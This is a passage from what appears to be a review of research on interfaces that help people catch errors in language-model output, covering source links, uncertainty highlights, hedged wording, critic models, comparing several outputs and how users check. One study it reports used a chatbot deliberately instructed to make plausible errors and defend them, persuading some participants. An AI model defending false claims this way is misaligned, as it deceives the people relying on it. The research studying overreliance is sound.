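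### Why links rarely reveal omissions

A provenance link can help readers find a claim the model added, because they can follow the link and see that the source doesn't support the claim. But when the model leaves something out, there is no text to attach a link to. A doctor could check every link in the summary of a hospital stay and still not learn that the summary left out an allergy.

Links can expose a misrepresentation only if they show enough of the source. A link that displayed only the copied figures for twins would have seemed to confirm Google's answer. Short excerpts carry a similar risk for people who are collecting information. In a study by Butcher and colleagues, cited by Irons and colleagues, people worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text but were more likely to miss key information.

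Software has to start from the source to reveal omissions, checking which of its claims are missing from the answer. PaperTrail's red cards do this, but they depend on how well the software identifies claims in the papers. In a test on biomedical abstracts, it found 88% of the claims that people had marked. It found 62% on another collection, where the reference claims came from an older language model. PaperTrail also displays only the claims that a language model classifies as relevant to the user's question. The absence of a red card is therefore weak evidence that the answer is complete.

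Xu and colleagues use a map to show large omissions from a summary of many documents. Their software places similar documents close together and marks each sentence of the summary near the documents that contributed most to it. In one demonstration, the summary was of 30 business articles and 30 science articles. Its sentences clustered around the business articles, while a group of 26 documents on topics such as dark matter had none nearby. A reader who checked only the links in the summary could have confirmed every sentence without noticing that the summary left out most of the science.

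Xu and colleagues had 18 people use this map, a second map that arranges documents by how they relate to the summary, and an ordinary list. Participants answered ten questions with each layout, using a different collection of 60 documents each time. They averaged 6.3 correct answers with the list and 8.6 with each map. All three layouts had the same claims, verdicts and links to evidence, so the improvement came from how the maps arranged the documents.

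The share of correct answers rose most, by 56 to 78 percentage points, on questions about which topics the documents covered and how many documents discussed a given topic. People need this information to notice that a summary has skipped a topic. The maps are less likely to reveal a single missing fact, such as an exception in one paragraph of a document that the summary otherwise covers.

The layouts showed no significant overall differences on questions about contradicted or unsupported claims. The interface labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence, so participants may have been able to answer by reading the labels. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong label.

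Lee and colleagues point out that some omissions remain invisible whatever the interface shows. Users can look up an unfamiliar fact that the system retrieves, and they may notice and investigate when it misses a fact they already know. But when a fact is both missing from the retrieved evidence and unknown to the user, nothing on the screen prompts the user to look for it. Two of the food scientists suspected that VArify's evidence on heart disease was incomplete because it included so few foods, but a patient who asked the same question would probably have had no reason to suspect this.

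## Marking which parts of an output may be wrong

Links to sources leave readers to decide which claims to check, and a reader short of time may well spend it checking correct ones. An interface can help by pointing out the doubtful parts. It might show a general warning, a hedge such as "I'm not sure", a percentage, a coloured background behind certain words or a flag raised by a second AI. All of these except the general warning need a signal that distinguishes doubtful claims from sound ones.

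### Where the signal comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Software can colour words that had a low probability. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, score a word made of several tokens by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. If the tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average corresponds to a probability of about 0.71, and subtracting that from 1 gives the word an uncertainty score of about 0.29.

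A low probability often means only that the model had several good ways to continue. As Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, a model naming a new variable in a program can choose from many reasonable names, so each gets a low probability although none would be a mistake. A false statement can also get a high probability if it is the sort of thing people usually write.

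Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. If ten answers give six different birth years for a poet, the model is probably guessing. But *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents software for estimating uncertainty about individual phrases, warns that this method gives the lowest uncertainty estimate when a model repeats the same false claim in every answer.

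Software can also prompt the model to rate its confidence in the whole answer or in each step of its reasoning. But Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often remain overconfident even when they are wrong.

A system other than the model that wrote the text can also identify possible errors. A separate program can learn from people's past edits to predict which words a user will change. A second model can compare each claim with a source, as in the system that caught the wrong hurricane category.

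A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of the claims scored 80%, about 80% should be true, and if only 60% are, the system is overconfident. But good calibration isn't enough to help people find errors. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong. A system that scores every claim 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reader decide what to check. Another system scores 72 of the claims 97%, and 70 of them are right. It scores the other 28 claims 71%, and 20 of them are right. This system is also well calibrated, and 8 of the 10 errors are among the 28 claims with the lower score, so the reader can check those first.

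### General warnings

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments relevant to chatbots that give out information for an organization, such as an airline's customer service bot. They found that general warnings that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they examined.

Their review distinguishes three things that experiments often treat as one. Scepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly.

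In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims it had generated. Kıyak and colleagues found that the standard ChatGPT warning made no significant difference to whether medical students took the chatbot's advice when using it to work out diagnoses.

Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic problems and on estimating quantities from pictures. A permanent disclaimer and coloured words each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. This resembles the suspicious user in the earlier example, who caught more errors partly by rejecting more of everything. In some conditions people also became more confident after relying on wrong advice or ignoring correct advice.

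Warnings that AI can make mistakes may do little because people already know this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents marked the parts of sample messages they liked or disliked, "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5 likes for every dislike, while "Verify the results" got 4. Some wanted to know how to verify the results. These are opinions about wording, so they don't show that the more popular message would make anyone check.

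About three-quarters of respondents who gave a usable answer said they check AI output at least some of the time, though people tend to overstate good habits in surveys. Eleven percent said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which catches absurd answers but not plausible ones.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Based on Full Fact's tests, for example, a chatbot could tell British users to check which UK nation a rule applies to. Such a warning is more useful than a reminder that chatbots make mistakes, but someone has to find the pattern of errors first and update the warning when the model changes.

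### Hedged answers

A hedge applies to a particular answer, so a system can, at least in principle, reserve it for doubtful answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a search engine that used a language model. It reports that hedges reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate, particularly when the hedge was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") rather than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

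Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In Zhou and colleagues' *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people answering trivia questions could rely on a model's answer or look up the answer themselves.

| How the answer began | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
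| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage in the full list is a multiple of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 judgments. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, but the gap between 4% and 96% clearly isn't. People relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, about as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", so they take an answer with no hedge as fairly confident.

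Because people respond so strongly to wording, a wrong answer worded as certain will persuade nearly everyone, and hedging every answer will send people to look up answers that were right. In experiments that Blanchard and colleagues summarize, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's wording to match its internal confidence, and people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is better than a general fall in trust, but it depends on the model's internal confidence being informative about whether its answers are right.

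### Coloured numbers in search and coloured words in code

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging experiment on coloured text. People had to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment with 90 people, the AI search tool ran on GPT-3.5, which tended to give one car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of down. On that comparison, 47% of people using the AI tool chose correctly, against 93% of those using an ordinary search engine.

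The second experiment used the older GPT-3 instead of GPT-3.5, which did not provide token probabilities. All 120 participants used AI search. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers in red when their probability was 50% or less, and the third saw the same red numbers and the rest in green. On two easy comparisons, the groups did about equally well. On the hard one, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green.

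The marks worked because people searched again. Among participants whose first search asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 who saw coloured numbers made a meaningful follow-up search on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy task before it. Of those who saw plain text, 2 of 19 did so on each task. The colours changed how people checked and relied on the tool's answers, but the groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they thought the tool was. This is roughly the reverse of what Spearing and colleagues found.

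But the red marks in this experiment were unusually reliable. Spatharioti and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first search of the hard task, and they designed that task so that the wrong numbers would tend to have low probabilities. This is a reasonable way to test whether people respond to a good signal, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a wrong number marked in green, the case designers should worry about most.

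Vasconcelos and colleagues compared highlights based on a poor signal of error, low token probability, with highlights based on a good one, how likely programmers were to edit a token. Thirty programmers each had up to ten minutes for each of three short tasks, starting from flawed code written by OpenAI's Codex. They saw no highlights on one task and a different kind of highlight on each of the other two. To predict edits, the researchers had nine other programmers fix the code in advance, six per task, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of code.

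| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | not asked | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on predicted edits than with highlights on low-probability code, but their speed advantage over having no highlights was only marginally significant (p = .066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability code had no measurable benefit over no highlights. These highlights often fell on correct code, such as the start of a function, and one programmer called them noise and ignored them.

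This comparison makes the predicted edits look more useful than they would be in practice, because the program had been trained on people's corrections to the same code it was marking. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on the edits that users of coding assistants make every day. Even then, it would predict what programmers tend to change, so it would not mark bugs that most of them overlook.

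Codex and GPT-3 are long out of date, but newer work doesn't suggest that colouring improbable words has become a reliable aid. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from gpt-4o-mini, half of whose answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red backgrounds behind uncertain words. Participants could open links and search the web.

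People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI more than people who saw no uncertainty information. Scores for whole answers and for reasoning steps didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked the web less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

The scores for each step thus reduced verification without increasing agreement, another case of a cue changing one behaviour but not another. The experiment can't show that the amount of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in appearance and in the source of their scores. The coloured words were based on token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design as reflecting how such displays work in practice.

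### Errors without a mark

*SpanUQ* warns that if red marks doubtful text, readers may think someone has checked the unmarked text. Suppose the interface flags the 28 claims with the lower score in the earlier answer with 100 claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

A user who checks only the 28 flagged claims, and checks them well, finds eight of the ten errors. Checking 28 claims at random would find about three. The flags therefore help a lot, even though 20 of them are false alarms.

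Two errors remain among the 72 claims she hasn't checked. An unflagged claim now has about a 3% chance of being wrong, down from 10% before she saw the flags, so she is right to trust it more. But if she treats 3% as zero, she will accept both errors, and one of them might be a wrong drug dose.

The errors a marker misses probably aren't random either. A marker that relies on the model's uncertainty will miss errors the model is confident about. One that compares claims with sources will tend to miss errors of context. Google's figures for twins all appeared on the page it cited, so a checker that looked only for the numbers would have passed them all.

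Better models can make false alarms more of a nuisance. Suppose only two claims in 100 were wrong, and the marker still caught 80% of errors and flagged 22% of correct claims. It would flag about 23 claims, and only one or two of them would be wrong. Someone who checks twenty flagged claims in a row and finds no errors may reasonably stop checking.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the most doubtful details in a long answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used it and, for comparison, a simpler display that rated every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each person could make five checks per answer. With the simpler display, they used an average of 1.75 checks on details that turned out to contain no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their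 judgments of the details they checked were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Both displays used the same underlying estimates for individual statements, so much of the improvement probably came from how U-Lens organized and explained the doubts. Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to facts they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. In a preliminary study, people reading unmarked texts by the open model Qwen3-8B had tended to suspect very specific details, vague passages and contradictions, and an ordinary-looking birthplace fits none of these categories.

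But the main measure was how few checks people wasted, not how many errors they missed. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. A third, however, spent extra time looking for problems the system had not marked, which cancels some of the time saved.

These remarks are good evidence that people notice the temptation, but weaker evidence of how often they give in to it. The coding experiment offers a rough behavioural test, and it suggests that programmers treated unmarked code much as they would have without highlights. When the tool highlighted predicted edits, they left 87.1% of unhighlighted tokens unchanged. When it highlighted nothing, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens the tool would have highlighted, of which they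 left only 53.5% unchanged. Highlighted tokens made up about 23% of the code, judging by the reported averages, so programmers working without highlights left (79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) ÷ 0.77, or about 87%, of the other tokens unchanged.

One of the coding tasks also contained an error that the predicted edits didn't mark. Deleting the single highlighted character was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with that highlight submitted code with this error, compared with two of the eleven with no highlights. These numbers are far too small to show whether the highlight made the error more likely. But those three submitted sooner on average than the others who made the error, which Vasconcelos and colleagues think may be a sign of overreliance.

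Designers can reduce the danger by making clear what it means when a claim is unmarked. Mei and colleagues recommend telling users what the system has and hasn't checked, and letting them switch between the list of doubts and the full text. A claim that software checked against a source and found supported should look different from one it never examined. Marking confident claims in green is also risky, because it can make a wrong claim look endorsed. Like provenance links, these marks don't show what the output left out.

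### Using a second model as a critic

An imperfect checker can be useful even if it makes more mistakes than the writer. In the example with 100 claims, the writer makes ten errors. The checker misses two of them and raises 20 false alarms, for a total of 22 mistakes. But a user who follows up its flags ends up with two errors instead of ten.

This is possible because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. An error by the writer may lead the user to believe something false, while a false alarm from the critic leads her to make an unnecessary check. The critic helps provided that the user can settle each dispute by looking at the evidence. A judge who has only the summary can't do that and has to choose which AI to believe. If she struck out everything the critic flagged, she would remove eight false statements but also 20 true ones, one of which might matter to the sentence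 she imposes.

Experimental results are similarly mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research by Si and colleagues in which help from a language model made people better at checking claims, unless the model was convincingly wrong, in which case it made them worse. The one-sided AI explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment did similar harm.

A critic is more likely to help if it has information that the writer lacked or neglected. A model that reviews its own answer from memory may repeat the same false claim, just as it may repeat it across ten samples. One of Mei and colleagues' participants avoided asking the original model about its own claims, expecting it to defend them. A model that compares each claim with a document doesn't rely on memory alone. The audit of Google's AI Overviews used a model this way, and people nearly always agreed with its verdicts.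 The software that checked hospital summaries could also point out omissions.

The case for using critics is therefore much stronger when they object than when they approve. If an objection appears beside the relevant passage, readers can check the evidence and usually see whether the objection is wrong. An approval gives them a reason not to check, so a mistaken one may never be noticed. An interface could show only the critic's objections and label the remaining claims "no problem found" instead of "verified".

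## Showing several outputs side by side

A critic that flags errors won't show users that a correct answer is only one of several they could have received. The same prompt can produce many different answers because a language model picks each word from a range of likely ones. Most chat interfaces show only one of these answers, which makes the model's choices look inevitable.

Suppose a student asks for an email to her professor and gets one that opens with an apology. The apology is an AI choice, but nothing on the screen shows her that the email could have opened differently. If a second draft beside it opens with a direct request, she can see that the apology was optional and decide whether she wants it, even if she had no view on apologies beforehand.

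### Why people notice differences

Glassman and colleagues draw on two theories of how people learn from examples. According to one of them, variation theory, people may not notice a feature, or even be able to think about it, until they have seen it vary. In an example from the education researcher Ference Marton, someone who had only ever seen one colour would have no concept of colour until they saw a second and realised that colour can vary.

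According to structure-mapping theory, people compare things by matching corresponding parts, such as the opening lines of two emails, and then noticing how those parts differ. Gentner and Markman found that people list more differences, and subtler ones, between similar things than between dissimilar ones. This may be because people care more about differences between corresponding parts, or because those differences are easier to work out. Either way, designers should make it easy to see which parts correspond.

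The theories also suggest what people will miss. In Dow and colleagues' study of parallel prototyping, where a designer develops several versions of a design at once, people who reviewed two prototypes together commented on the differences but not on what the two had in common. Glassman and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may have assumed the designer didn't want feedback on shared features, or that the differences may have taken up their attention. Asking about the shared features might be enough if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, reviewers may need to see a version without those features.

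Structure-mapping theory helps explain why the conflicting folate doses made Glassman look further. Both answers seemed to address the same question, so she could easily compare the doses and notice the tenfold gap. If she had seen only one of them, she would have had no reason to suspect that the answer depended on a risk group she hadn't considered.

She saw both doses only because the answers came from different pages. If she had asked one chatbot the same question ten times, every answer might have given the same dose in slightly different words. The differences people can notice therefore depend on whether the designer varies the wording, the source, the model or the prompt.

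### Lining up fifty answers

People who build products on language models already compare many outputs, usually with poor tools. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who worked with these models, including doctors, artists and company founders. All eight inspected outputs by hand, and many pasted them into spreadsheets. One founder printed a thousand outputs and read them all.

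A long list of answers to the same prompt shows every difference, but readers have to find the differences in a wall of similar text. Gero and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Positional Diction Clustering that matches up similar sentences:

1. The software splits every answer into sentences and puts each sentence in its own group.
2. It compares every pair of sentences and scores how many words they share, relative to their combined length.
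3. Starting with the most similar pair, it merges two groups if the sentences are similar enough in wording and appear at about the same point in their answers.
4. It makes a merge only if at least 70% of the sentences in the new group would come from different answers. This keeps the groups focused on comparisons between answers.
5. It leaves a sentence on its own if nothing in the other answers matches it.

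The interface can display the groups in two ways. The grid view shows complete answers next to each other and gives matching sentences the same background colour. The interleaved view splits up the answers and lists each group's sentences one below another. It greys out any word that matches the one in the same position in the line above.

Suppose one answer contains "Adults should take 400 micrograms of folic acid daily" and another contains the same sentence with "4,000" in place of "400". The sentences share eight of their nine words, so the software would probably group them. In the interleaved view, "4,000" would be the only black word in the second line. But if the second sentence began with "Most adults", every later word would shift one place and stop matching, so the whole line would stay black.

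In the grid view, both sentences would have the same colour, which signals that they are alike. One participant in Gero and colleagues' experiment stopped reading highlighted sentences in full once they looked similar to ones already read. Skimming like this saves time, but the reader could miss a dose that is ten times too high.

The experiment compared the new interface with a plain list. The 24 participants, all graduate students, first chose the best of nine AI rewrites of an email and edited it. The interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. Every participant rated the final email above 5 out of 7, so there was little room for improvement. Some liked seeing all nine emails together, while one found it "too much information".

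In the other, harder task, participants saw 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 and had up to ten minutes to list differences between the two models. They listed significantly more differences with the new interface (p < .01) and strongly preferred it. They also worked longer with it (9.7 minutes against 8.8), and those who spent more time tended to list more differences. Gero and colleagues suggest that the interface helped by keeping people engaged. But the score was the number of differences people listed, so mistaken ones counted as much as real ones.

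Reading many outputs can also reveal rare failures. Gero and colleagues had people try the interface on their own work in eight case studies. One participant, writing a prompt for giving feedback on journalism, noticed that it failed once in 50 answers. She planned to build the prompt into a web application, where a bad output would break later steps. If a prompt fails at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 2%, that is about 18% with ten answers and 64% with fifty.

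The matching worked less well for other material. One participant generated stories and poems that varied so much that the grid view highlighted nothing. In other cases the software highlighted so much that the groups were hard to tell apart. A participant studying possible confusion between trademarks found the interleaved view hard to use because it separated sentences from their context. That is a serious weakness in a tool for judging outputs, since missing context made Google's figures for twins misleading.

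### Matching sentences by purpose

Counting shared words works for answers from one model, which tend to be similar to one another, but it works poorly for texts by different authors, who may describe similar things in different words. *AbstractExplorer*, by Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), describes a tool that matches sentences by their purpose instead. The researchers tested it on the abstracts of 1,057 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction.

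A language model sorts every sentence into one of five categories, such as findings or gaps in earlier work. It then splits the sentence into chunks and gives each chunk one of nine roles, such as "methodology" or "participants". The interface shows each role in its own colour, groups sentences that contain the same sequence of roles, and aligns them at the start of a chosen role.

A researcher who wants to know how many people usually take part in such experiments can read down a column of participant numbers, each shown in its original sentence from an abstract. She can click on any sentence to see the full abstract, or describe her own category and have the model find sentences that fit.

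People wrote these abstracts, but an AI model sorts the text, and some of its errors are easier to notice than others. If the model gives a chunk the wrong role, the reader can see the text and its colour together, but if it puts a whole sentence in the wrong category, the sentence is missing from the list where she would look for it. One of 12 researchers who saw early mock-ups said of a search feature that would use a language model that, without a way to verify the results, "there's no way for me to know what I have missed". The full abstract helps readers judge a sentence they have found, but it doesn't help them find one that the model has misfiled.

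Gu and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 people using versions of the tool with different features, and found that the ordering, colours and alignment worked best together. In a separate study, 16 people used the tool to explore the abstracts. They read across a larger and more varied set of papers and could more easily see how the papers were related. These findings support the idea that lining up corresponding parts helps people compare texts, but they don't show whether people would notice a misfiled sentence.

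### Comparing two answers claim by claim

AI companies often train chatbots by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. When the answers are long, a rater has to remember one while reading the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed *DxHF* to make the comparison easier. GPT-4 splits both answers into short claims that each contain one piece of information, using the original words where possible. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey.

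The two lists of claims appear between the original answers. Lines connect similar claims, and a keyword on each line shows what they have in common. When the rater points at a claim, the interface highlights its counterparts in the other list. A claim with no line may be missing from the other answer, so the display can reveal omissions that would be hard to spot in either answer alone, but not those common to both.

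Shi and colleagues recruited 160 people online and had each compare five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Participants' choices matched the preferences recorded in an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = .029). The gain was slightly larger, at 6.4 percentage points, when the researchers excluded people who were fully certain of their choices. Participants took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF. Over 100 pairs, that would mean about five more matching choices for half an hour of extra work.

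Shi and colleagues measured accuracy by how often people agreed with earlier raters about which answer was more helpful, so this improvement doesn't show that people caught more false claims. The result also rests on only ten pairs of answers. The researchers had removed pairs that needed specialist knowledge and pairs in which one answer was much longer than the other, but raters may most need help with those.

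In another experiment with 36 people, ranking the claims helped participants focus on key information, and linking them made comparison easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF is less suitable for judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole.

Splitting a text can also separate a claim from its conditions. The earlier sentence about a blood pressure drug might become "The drug lowered blood pressure in most patients" and "The patients were under sixty". If the software rated the second claim less relevant, it would fade the condition that a woman of seventy most needs to see. She could still find it in the original answer, but the list of claims might not prompt her to look.

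### How people interpret disagreement

A single confident answer can seem reliable even though the model might give a different one on another attempt. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether showing people this randomness, called stochasticity, would change how they see the model.

Each of the 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, considered one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, a logic puzzle, or a request for advice on work-life balance. After answering it themselves, they saw, in varying order, one answer from GPT-4, ten answers in plain text, and another ten with matching sentences coloured by Gero and colleagues' method. They also filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the system seemed.

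The display had no significant overall effect on any of these ratings. With only 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also considered the same question with every display, so what they learned from one could affect their ratings of the next. The questionnaires didn't measure whether the extra answers helped people reach the right conclusion.

The interviews suggest that people respond to disagreement between outputs in different ways. One participant with the logic puzzle was more inclined to trust a single answer, but concluded from seeing several different ones that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Designers would hope for this reaction. But a participant with the lightbulb question thought the varied answers made the model seem knowledgeable, whether or not all the facts were true. Another, who had asked for advice, trusted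 the system more because the ten answers would always include something to approve of. Choosing the answer one already agrees with is reasonable for advice on work-life balance but a poor way to settle a question of fact.

Agreement among outputs could be very persuasive. One participant, asked about Jupiter, said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another took the repetition as a sign that the model might be drawing on a reliable source. Both happened to be right to trust the answer, since Jupiter is denser than Saturn.

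### When the outputs share a mistake

A simple vote among outputs can fail badly, as it does on the logic puzzle. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The puzzle asks which of them has an older brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In the ten plain-text answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, GPT-4 named Keira first in eight and Clarissa first in two. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong, and more confident than someone who had seen only one answer.

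Reading the explanations would have helped more than counting the names. One answer begins by naming Keira, then reasons that her brother must be younger because she is the oldest, and ends by naming Clarissa. Contradictions like this can warn people that an output is unreliable, as Kim and colleagues also found. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably solve this puzzle easily. But people who compare a model's answers will still miss a mistake the model makes every time, as will software that treats agreement as confidence.

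Using several models or websites should help if they make different mistakes. But answers from two models may rely on the same page, as Google's two answers about twins did. An interface could group answers that share a source to help people count them as one.

Reading extra outputs also takes time. The participant who found the failure in 50 answers was working with texts of about 250 words each, and reading all 12,500 words would take about an hour at a normal speed. This is worthwhile for someone testing a prompt that thousands of people will use, but few people would spend that long looking up a folate dose. Swoopes and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between one answer and ten, but they think some participants may not have fully engaged with all ten. People who skim ten answers and see only that they look alike may become more confident without having checked anything.

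Showing fewer options saves time but may not broaden people's thinking. Anchoring is the pull that the first answer someone sees has on their later judgment, and a small set of similar answers may have much the same effect. A student who sees three drafts that all open with an apology may choose the best apology without considering whether to apologize. CorpusStudio, the writing tool that retrieves sentences from earlier work, shows up to fifty examples in parallel and disables copy and paste. Swoopes and colleagues explain in their report on the legal interviews that this design was meant to help writers learn from the general pattern without anchoring on one sentence. That reasoning is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the design works.

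Variation theory and structure-mapping theory have conflicting implications for how similar the outputs should be. Outputs have to be similar for people to line up their parts, but people are likely to overlook whatever stays the same. The nine emails in Gero and colleagues' experiment had a common structure, which some participants used to compare them section by section. That structure may also have made participants less likely to think of organizing the email differently.

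Software can vary outputs deliberately. *Evalet* (2025) describes an earlier tool for writers, Luminate, that guides a language model to produce outputs that differ along key dimensions and arranges them by those dimensions. A tool like this could ensure that at least one email had no apology. But a person or model still has to decide which dimensions matter, and people may not notice the ones left out.

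People can sometimes think of alternatives that the model's outputs leave out. One participant in the experiment on randomness noticed that the model's advice on work-life balance left out some approaches, such as delegating tasks. Everyone in that experiment had answered the question before seeing any output, so this participant could compare the model's answers with their own.

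## The effort of checking, and designs that make people stop and think

Source links, flags and extra outputs help only if people take the time to use them. Most people say they check, but in the survey by Kelley and colleagues, only 13% of those who gave a usable answer said they always do, and 18% said they don't.

Many people who checked AI output had something to lose. Some were responsible for the result at work, some had to follow a company policy, and some didn't want to look stupid to their readers. People who didn't check tended to say that they used AI only for unimportant things, that they trusted it, or that checking would use up the time it saved. Some had checked at first but stopped once they trusted the answers. About a quarter of respondents mentioned comparing AI output with another source, such as a search engine or the pages the AI had cited. More may do so, because the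 question was open-ended and people didn't have to describe everything they do.

People sometimes fail to check AI output even when errors have serious consequences. Blanchard and colleagues point out that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for submitting AI-written documents with invented citations. They also cite research suggesting that people in a cooperative conversation rarely question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. A fluent chatbot answer contains little that would prompt them.

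### How people handle output that contains errors

Watching people work shows more about overreliance than asking them about it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot instructed to make plausible errors and defend them. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, each within 15 minutes. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by counting the planted errors in the final text. For the ranking, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot.

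They also recorded every click, scroll, keystroke and paste, and used software to group similar stretches of activity. Five patterns were associated with high or low overreliance. When planning the trip, people who overrelied pasted text five or six times a minute without editing it, while more careful people pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. When summarizing, people who overrelied scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and pasted a long passage, while others changed individual words. When ranking, people who overrelied went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. None of the patterns linked to high overreliance included a long spell of reading at the start of a task.

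The patterns linking copying to errors are close to true by definition, because someone who pastes a summary with eleven errors and doesn't edit it will hand in all eleven.

The fifth pattern is more informative because it involves people who had noticed that something might be wrong. They paused for a long time during the ranking task, then questioned the chatbot about its answer. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another argued with the chatbot and said "it convinced me". This chatbot had been instructed to defend its errors, and one without those instructions might have changed its answer more often, but asking the same system again is still a risky way to check.

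Only nine people showed this last pattern, and the experiment can't establish whether any of the five behaviours causes overreliance. A tight deadline or a lack of interest could make people both paste more and miss more errors.

People can also be unaware of what is in a text they are about to publish. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 people use GPT-5.4 to help write a public notice, such as an advertisement for a roommate or an announcement of a club trip. Each person then took a four-option multiple-choice test on facts in their own finished draft. Participants answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

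The 62 participants' confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to whether they were right. They were right 92% of the time when they felt most confident. But a third of all the wrong answers came with high confidence, and 36 participants gave at least one such answer. An interface that relied on people to ask for help when they felt unsure would not catch these errors.

People recognized 68% of the AI-supplied facts they had left unedited in the draft and 79% of those they had revised repeatedly. Copying the AI's exact words made almost no difference. Editing may help people take in a fact, but people may also be more likely to edit facts they already care about.

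Recognizing a fact is only a first step towards checking it. Someone can remember that the draft announcement gives 7:30 as the check-in time without knowing whether that is correct. But someone who can't recognize what the draft says about check-in probably hasn't checked it carefully.

### When checking is worth the effort

People who skip a check may be making a reasonable choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. A simple way to express this is that checking pays when

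*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

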